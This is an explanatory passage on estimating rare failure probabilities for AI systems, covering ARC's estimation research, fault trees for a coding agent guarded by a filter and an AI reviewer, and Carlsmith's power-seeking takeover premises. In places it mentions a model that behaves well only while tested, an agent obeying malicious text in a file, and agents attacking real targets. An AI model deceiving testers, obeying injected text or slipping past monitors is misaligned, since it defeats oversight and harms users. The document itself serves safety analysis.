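For a network with n units per layer, one run takes about n² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for an error of ε, so the total number of operations grows as n²/ε². For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small ε, ARC's algorithm reaches the same accuracy with a number of operations that grows as n/ε², a factor of n fewer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the full paper by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues, gives the proofs.

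The best versions of the algorithm also beat sampling in practice. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, they did so across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. The gains were even larger for very unlikely events. Using about as much computation as N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30%. At that ratio, the computation needed for a million samples would give a usable estimate of a probability of 10⁻⁸, even though a million samples have only a 1% chance of containing such an event.

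These savings are in arithmetic operations. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to speed it up. The number of operations it needs also grows faster with the number of layers than it does for sampling, and matching sampling on networks whose depth grows along with their width remains an open problem.

The largest restriction is that the networks were untrained. Networks with random weights do nothing useful, so estimates of their failure rates have little practical use. Estimation is also easier for them, because their activations stay close to Gaussian and the lowest-order departures from Gaussian matter most. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, such as 20 features that fire together, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction.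 The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's reason for thinking that this can work is a conjecture, set out in Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The matching sampling principle holds that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that the estimator with this explanation

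- takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs;
- has an average squared error no larger than those samples would give;
- is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of the last condition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0, and the first 100 inputs checked all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 known cases, so its estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. To reach 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

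The conjecture is that this need not be a handicap. Suppose we would estimate from simple reasoning that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 inputs. ARC argues that if the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it, and an explanation can identify the cause. For example, if only the first ten bits of the input matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them.

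An explanation could simply state the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, because some networks contain irreducible randomness. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure to exploit. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, then estimating each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, which is enough to estimate the catastrophe's probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

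So far the support comes from special cases. ARC reports algorithms that compete with sampling on random networks and on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. None of these cases shows that short explanations exist for trained language models.

Even if explanations of a network's behaviour exist, somebody has to find them. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, studying the finished network would not reveal them in the worst case. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, gives this as a reason to record structure as it forms during training. A stronger version of the conjecture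 states that the explanation can be built this way in no more time than the training takes. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not do this.

### What a real model would require

Accurate estimation is infeasible in general, because it would solve problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. One such problem is counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". A random assignment satisfies one such clause with probability 7/8. If 100 clauses were independent, it would satisfy all of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate is correct on average for clauses chosen at random. But if every clause contains x₁, all of them hold whenever x₁ is true, so the probability is at least 50%.

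A trained network resembles the second list more than the first, since training selected its weights for a purpose. ARC replies that training was itself efficient, so whatever information it used to select the weights should also be available to an estimator. ARC hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that would cause harm deliberately, including one that behaves well only while tested, because such a model should fail far more often than one that could fail only by accident. This goal is more modest than accurate estimates in every case, which ARC does not expect, but nobody has yet shown how to reach it for a trained network of any size.

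The method also needs a formal detector for the bad outcome. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action, giving that system more time and letting it run experiments. The detector's misses and false alarms would distort the estimate just as they distort a rate measured in tests.

Another difficulty is that real conversations are harder to describe mathematically than the independent tokens Wu and Hilton used as inputs. According to the personal account from ARC, researchers must learn from samples what users ask, and this is safe because users' requests, unlike the model's weights, have not been through a training process that might have made them deceptive. ARC has spent little time on the remaining task of turning those samples into a distribution that an estimator can use.

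The largest trained language model in any of these experiments had four layers, and the behaviour studied was a single token, which a developer could block. The harms that worry people usually take a long series of outputs and actions. Wu and Hilton note that the formal definition of an event also covers broader cases, such as another model judging that a piece of code contains a bug, but their methods have not been tried on one. The same personal account says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure to produce one would be "a huge red flag" for the programme.

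## Scenario analysis with fault trees and event trees

Scenario analysis breaks the path to an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each step, and combines them. It suits accidents that nobody has seen or can stage, if the steps are common enough to measure or familiar enough to judge. For example, a company may never have seen its AI agent delete a customer's live database, but it can find out how often the agent issues a destructive command and how often each safeguard misses one. Engineers diagram the steps with a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes, or an event tree, which starts from a first mishap and works forwards to the possible outcomes.

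### A tree for a coding agent

Suppose the agent works on live systems behind two safeguards. A filter blocks destructive commands, and a second language model reviews each command before it runs. An analyst builds the fault tree in four steps:

1. Define the accident, or top event, and its unit of exposure. Here it is the deletion of a live database, per task.
2. List what has to happen for the accident to occur. The agent must issue the command, the filter must miss it and the reviewer must approve it. All three are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an "and" gate.
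3. Do the same for each of these causes. The agent might issue the command because it misreads the request or because it obeys malicious text in a file. Either is enough, so an "or" gate joins them.
4. Stop at causes whose probability somebody can measure or judge, and calculate upwards from there.

At an "or" gate, the probability that at least one of two independent causes occurs is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their probabilities. This is close to a + b when both are small. At an "and" gate, the probability that both causes occur is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If misreading produces a destructive command in 4 of 100,000 tasks and malicious text does so in 6, the total is about one task in 10,000. If two safeguards each miss one such command in 1,000, independently of each other, the probability of the top event is about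 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻¹⁰ per task.

The event tree follows the same path in the other direction. The agent runs 10 million tasks a month and issues 1,000 destructive commands. The filter stops all but one of them on average, and the reviewer has a one in 1,000 chance of missing that one. The company loses a database about once in 1,000 months, or 83 years. Another branch could show whether a backup restores the data, which would separate a short outage from a permanent loss.

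*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes fault trees and event trees as ways of selecting a manageable part of the same network of causes. For a real reactor, that network may contain billions of paths, so the analyst has to choose which to follow. The report adds that yes-or-no branches fit some events badly, since a valve can leak instead of being open or shut, and fires vary in size. Similarly, an AI agent could delete ten records rather than a whole database. The analyst can add a branch for each degree of damage, but the tree soon becomes hard to manage.

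### Two safeguards with one weakness

The figure of 83 years depends on the two safeguards failing independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. For instance, the filter and the reviewer might both rely on the same list of live databases and miss any database not on it.

Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause affecting both. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about

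βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q at one in 1,000 and β at 10%, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is less than 10⁻⁶. The safeguards therefore fail together about 100 times as often as they would if they were independent. For the coding agent, the formula gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail, per million destructive commands | Average time between lost databases |
|---|---|---|
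| 0% | 1 | 83 years |
| 0.1% | 2 | 42 years |
| 1% | 11 | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 101 | 10 months |
| 50% | 500 | 2 months |

A third safeguard with the same weakness would make little difference. At 10%, it would lower the joint failure rate from 101 to 100 per million.

For the event tree, the company must measure how often the reviewer misses destructive commands that the filter has already missed. This rate is about 10%, whereas a test of the reviewer on all destructive commands would give 0.1%. Ordinary use supplies only about one destructive command a month that gets past the filter, so a red team would have to produce more.

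Safeguards can fail together even without a shared flaw, because some commands are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 1% of destructive commands are well disguised, and each safeguard independently misses a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each then misses one command in 1,000 overall, but both miss 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, the same as with a beta factor of 10%. In general, if θ is the chance that a safeguard misses a particular command, two equally good safeguards both miss with a probability of

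(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The calculation that assumes independence includes only the first term. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument in 1985 about separately written programs, whose programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming was designed to make failures independent. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

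Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. For each case, they compared all 241 outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

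Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a particular program from California failed too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures for that pair would have been 0.3.

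The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision they had to use. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

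Voting still helped. In figures they published later, a single program failed on average in 7 of 10,000 cases and a team of three in 0.4 of 10,000, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, teams would have failed in about 0.01 of 10,000 cases, a rate nearly 40 times lower still.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a founder of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that this was a casual classroom exercise. They said the program was small and written by students, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. They argued that a more disciplined process would have prevented most of the coincident failures.

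In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not establish independence. They also pointed out that shared faults were a larger proportion of those found after acceptance, when two of the five faults found were identical. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

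The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA project in which one of them took part. It used 20 programs, written by a method close to the one at UCLA, and its results also contradicted independence. The objection about size is still fair, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs. Their experiment refutes a general assumption of independence, but it doesn't give analysts a beta factor they can use for other systems.

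### Why independence cannot be verified at very low rates

Even if separately written versions had passed such a test, analysts could not rely on independence for the most demanding targets. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together about 3 times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, even though testers have observed no failure rate below one in a million. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

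The only reliable way to narrow that range is to measure how often versions fail together. Each pair must fail together less often than the whole system is allowed to fail. Measuring this takes as much testing as measuring the system directly, so the redundancy does not make verification easier.

A long test without a coincident failure is weak evidence that software versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. An analyst who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Experiments therefore can't confirm independence where failures are extremely rare, although they can refute it where failures are fairly common.

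### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and two groups repeated these tests in 2026. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

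Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for teams of three. This overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting easily corrects for one bad program in a team, but it doesn't help when two of the three make the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91. That is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, and the figure fell below 30% when all the solutions came from one model. A company that reviews its agent's work with a copy of the same model should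 probably expect more shared failures than one that uses a different model. But these experiments measured coding errors, so they don't directly give a beta factor for safeguards.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large test of fault trees and event trees on a system too complex to analyse exactly. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100. The team estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty factor of five.

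Lewis and colleagues, whom the Commission asked to review the study, called the method sound and thought regulators should use it more. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain the error bounds were too narrow. The data were sparse, the treatment of common causes was inadequate, and many uncertainties were lost during the calculation.

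Their most striking example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The team knew that a single rod fails to enter about once in 10,000 attempts, but not how often three fail together. For a lower bound, it assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives 10⁻¹². For an upper bound, it assumed that all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, which gives 10⁻⁶. It used the geometric mean of the two, 10⁻⁹, as its estimate. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered this lower bound absurdly low, and recommended reporting only bounds when the data cannot support a single figure.

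Supporters of the study disputed the direction of its error more than the size of its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by as much as a factor of four. But it also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

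In March 1979, six months after the review, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The study had identified small leaks and human errors as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were not acting on this. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but provided little evidence about the total risk. At a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%, rising to about 12% at the upper end of the study's range.

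### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

Before the Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that the low figures came from managers and the high ones from working engineers. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

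NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The 95% range for the risk per flight is about 0.4% to 5%, which includes the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million.

A base rate would also have shown that the managers' figure was too optimistic. Feynman reports that a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for early design errors and special care, the officer thought that a failure rate slightly better than 1 in 100 might be achievable, but probably not 1 in 1,000. The Challenger accident also involved a common cause, since cold weather had stiffened both the main rubber seal and its backup in the booster joint that failed.

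### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied the same kind of reasoning to a far less familiar accident. He estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. His argument is an event tree with only one path drawn. It has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

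| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
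| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities can account for a revision of that size. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points makes the product 12%, and lowering each by ten makes it 1.8%. The errors may well run in the same direction, since someone who underestimates how hard AI is to control will probably be too optimistic about several premises. The calculation is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two readers may both arrive at 5% for different reasons, and evidence about the third premise would then move one more than the other.

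### Recent risk assessments for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a more recent paper by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), follows the engineering tradition more closely. It sets out a procedure for assessing general-purpose AI systems. Assessors list the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, then trace paths from these to harm in society. They assign each path a band of likelihood and a band of severity, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the assessed risks in a report card. Bands suit such uncertain inputs better than exact figures, but for harms that have never occurred, assessors must still choose the bands largely by judgement.

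*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), presents nine quantitative models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The inputs are the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how these inputs change with an AI system's scores on two sets of hacking tasks. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. The results indicate that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets, though the size of these effects varies among the models.

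Modest increases in several inputs multiply, as this invented example shows. Suppose 100 groups each attack ten times a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives 50 successful attacks a year. If AI raises these inputs to 120 groups, 15 attacks and a 6% success rate, successful attacks more than double to 108, though no single input grows by more than half.

The uncertainties also multiply, and the combined uncertainty depends on whether the errors are correlated. If each of four inputs is uncertain by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all four errors run in the same direction, the factor is 81. Drawing each input separately in a simulation treats the errors as independent, which can repeat the mistake that Lewis and colleagues found in the reactor study.

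Test results can replace some of the judgements. For example, agents with their filters off attacked real targets in 10 of 122 runs of the AISI's hacking challenge. An analyst could use this rate for the first branch of a tree and add a branch for whether the filters fail. The filters' failure rate would have to come from attempts like those ten, since the average over all harmful requests could be much lower.

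### Two opposite errors

Detail makes a story seem more likely, even though each added condition can only lower its probability. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), even though the second event is only one way the first could happen. A vivid account of an AI agent that steals a password, copies itself and hides may mislead people in the same way.

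Splitting a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities counters this error but can introduce the opposite one. Six steps at 50% each give a total of 1.6%. But in a real chain, earlier steps often make later ones more likely. If the first step has a probability of 50% and each later one is 80% likely given those before it, the total is about 16%, ten times as high. An estimator makes this mistake if she judges each step on its own instead of assuming that the earlier steps have already happened.

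In August 2015, the political forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't prove a forecast wrong, but the stages clearly weren't independent, since a candidate who survives the early ones is likely to be strong in the later ones too. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

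Reluctance to give extreme probabilities to individual steps adds to the error, and can make the estimate for a long chain too low or too high. If ten steps are each 99% certain and an estimator calls each one 90%, she gets about 35% for the whole chain instead of about 90%. If she gives a safeguard failure a probability of 1 in 100 when the true figure is 1 in 10,000, her estimate for the whole path is 100 times too high.

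Estimating the probability of the same accident in two ways can reveal errors. An analyst can compare the product of the step probabilities with a base rate for similar accidents, as the range safety officer's count allowed for the Shuttle, or merge several steps into one and estimate its probability directly. If a six-step version gives 2% and a two-step version gives 15%, she should look for dependence between the steps before averaging the estimates.

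### Paths that nobody listed

A tree includes only the paths the analyst thought of. If the listed paths do not overlap and their probabilities are right, the total is a lower bound, because a missing path can only add to it. If an analyst finds three non-overlapping ways for an agent to leak private data, with probabilities of 5, 2 and 1 in a million tasks, the probability of a leak is at least 8 in a million. A fourth way that the analyst missed could be more probable than the other three together.

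Lewis and colleagues thought no tree could be complete in the mathematical sense. In their view, analysts need to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. They were not convinced that the reactor study had shown this for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people. Few analysts drawing a tree for AISI's hacking challenge would have included a branch in which one agent leaves public instructions that later agents find and use.

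The total is no longer a lower bound if the probabilities assigned to the listed paths are too high. The reactor study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they did in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, so some of its paths may have been less likely to end in a core melt than it calculated. This is one reason the reviewers could not say whether the total was too high or too low. Adding up overlapping paths also overstates the total, because it counts some accidents twice.

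An analyst can use past incidents to estimate roughly how much a tree leaves out. She could draw the tree without looking at the incident reports for similar agents, then check how many of the incidents follow one of its paths. If the tree covers 14 of 20, the missing paths account for 30% of those incidents, and she could raise her total from 8 in a million to about 11 in a million. With only 20 incidents, the missing share could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The correction also accounts only for the kinds of path that past systems could take, and a new agent with more abilities may have others.

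## Expert judgement about very small probabilities

Nearly every method described so far needs at least one number that nobody has measured. A Bayesian analysis of a test record with no failures needs a prior, and a fault tree may need the chance that a safeguard misses a new kind of command. Somebody has to supply that number by judgement, and organised ways of doing this are called expert elicitation. The organisers put the same precisely worded question to every expert, ask for reasons, and usually ask for a range as well as a best guess. Experts can always produce numbers this way, but there is little evidence about how accurate those numbers are for probabilities of one in 10,000 or below.

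### From opinion to number

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again, usually for two to five rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one senior person to decide the result. In an early trial, RAND's Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the true number was in the narrower range. Experts may move towards the group because they have heard a good argument or because they don't want to stand out, and it is impossible to tell which from their numerical answers alone.

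The Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, relies on open discussion instead. Each expert first privately writes down a median and quartiles, and a facilitator fits a probability distribution to them. The experts then compare their distributions and argue about the differences. Finally, they agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them all.

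Suppose an expert thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be above or below one in 10,000, with quartiles three times lower and three times higher. If the facilitator fits a log-normal curve to these judgements, its 95th percentile is about one in 690 and its mean is about 3.8 in 10,000, nearly four times the median. An operator needs the mean to predict incidents, and the mean depends heavily on the upper tail. But the expert said nothing about the tail beyond the upper quartile, so its shape comes from the facilitator's choice of curve. For very small probabilities, it is therefore worth asking the expert for a high percentile directly and showing them what the fitted curve implies.

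### Experts on nuclear protection software

The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) describes how contractors for the US nuclear regulator tried to elicit failure probabilities for software that shuts down a reactor. They built a belief network, a diagram of causes with a table of probabilities for each link, instead of asking for the failure probability directly. To calculate it, they multiplied the expected number of remaining defects by the chance that one defect causes a failure when the software has to act.

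Thirteen experts on software development first reviewed the diagram. Seven experts from the nuclear industry then estimated how many defects developers introduce at each phase of a project and how many their checks catch. Only two of the seven completed the whole questionnaire. In the last round, one expert for each of two real systems graded the quality of that system's development work.

The experts disagreed widely. The team measured program size in function points. For the first phase of an average-quality project, the experts' median estimates were 0.012, 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 4.0 defects per function point. A typical protection program has about 50 function points, so these estimates range from less than one defect to 200. Three experts put the chance that good checking would find a defect left over from an earlier phase at between 75% and 85%, and the other two put it at 30% and 12%.

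The final estimates were much closer together:

| System | Defects remaining (mean) | Failure probability per demand: median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system of a test reactor in Idaho | 6.0 | 9 in a million | 6.0 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Prototype Korean protection system | 9.9 | 19 in a million | 9.5 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 1,000 |

The experts' judgements did little more than adjust a base rate for these probabilities. The team had estimated from operating records that a typical protection program fails in about 5.5 of 10,000 demands, and divided this by the number of defects the network gave for a typical program. The two systems' means are only 1.1 and 1.7 times the typical figure. The base rate is itself weak, because the entries behind it add up to only about 4,460 demands without a failure. The team left out the one failure it knew of because nobody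 knew how many demands that type of equipment had met.

Published data on other software projects also reduced the effect of the experts' disagreements. When the team dropped the two most extreme opinions on defect density, the expected number of defects introduced changed by less than 5% in the first three phases, but fell by 21% in testing and 59% in installation. The NRC report warns against using the results to support regulatory decisions.

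### Cooke's classical model

The contractors had no way to tell which of the seven experts to believe. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model is meant to help analysts identify reliable experts by testing them. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

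Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the shares observed over N questions. The analyst calculates

2N × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and looks up how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For large N, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting p-value is the expert's statistical accuracy. Here are three invented experts with ten questions each:

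| Expert | Truth below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

C is badly overconfident, since C's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers but contained only four. An expert could score well on accuracy by always giving the same very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a chosen accuracy threshold get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product of the two scores.

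Accuracy affects the weights more than information does because it varies far more. If C's information score is twice A's, A still gets about 230 times as much weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 33 applications from 2006 to early 2015, the best expert on a panel typically had an accuracy score 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same applications were statistically accurate. This alone is a strong reason to test experts before relying on them.

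### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 32 of the 33 studies, performance weights gave a higher combined score than equal weights. But the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the weighted forecast. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. The answers to the questions the experts were consulted about usually remain unknown, so those questions can rarely be used, and researchers have instead set aside some of the calibration questions for testing. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, recounts a series of such attempts after he and Louis Goossens published a database of earlier studies in 2008.

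Robert Clemen began the dispute over performance weights by removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and scoring the forecast for the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights when they extended the test to 28 studies, but not when they extended it to 40.

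Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, and Colson and Cooke repeat his example. One expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the tester leaves out one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The tester then scores this forecast on the omitted tail, which it gave only a 32% chance. The same happens whichever toss is left out, so over all ten the weighted forecast looks about a hundred times worse than it did with the full data.

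The example depends on an exactly even split between heads and tails, which guarantees that each removed toss differs from the majority of those left. In ordinary random sequences, the removed toss would be independent of the others. The example still shows how sensitive the weights are to removing a single item, which is a problem for the method as well as the test. In real studies, removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more.

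Later tests removed more questions at once. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke applied corrected code to the 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Performance weights did better in 26, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. They also did better in most studies with other splits, though the difference could be chance when only 20% to 40% of the questions were used to set the weights.

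On new questions, performance-weighted forecasts were narrower than equally weighted ones but somewhat less reliable, with about twice the information and only about 75% of the statistical accuracy. That trade-off suits someone who wants a usable estimate of a river's fish population, but it is less clearly suitable when a decision depends on the upper tail of a failure rate. Ten questions can reveal that an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a limit that should be exceeded once in 1,000 times is exceeded that often.

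### Why track records hardly help

Another approach is to ask for probabilities of events and keep score over many of them. This works well for common events and badly for rare ones. Suppose an event of some kind truly has a 0.1% chance of happening in each case. One forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 1%. Each time the event fails to happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each time it happens, the evidence favours the second by a factor of ten. The expected gain per question, in logarithms, is

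0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067.

A likelihood ratio of 20 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 445 questions. For other rates, with a rival forecast that is always ten times too high, the numbers are:

| True rate | Rival forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 445 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 4,470 |
| One in a million | One in 100,000 | 447,000 |

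These figures are averages. In the second row, 331 questions are enough if the event never happens, but 587 are needed if it happens once. The questions must also be independent. A hundred forecasters who each answer the same ten questions still provide only ten outcomes.

Forecasts that are far too low are easier to detect. If the true rate is 1% and a forecaster always says 0.01%, about 83 questions are enough on average to reveal the error, because each occurrence is a hundred times more likely under the true rate than under the forecast. A track record can therefore discredit a greatly exaggerated claim of safety with far fewer forecasts than it would need to confirm a sound one.

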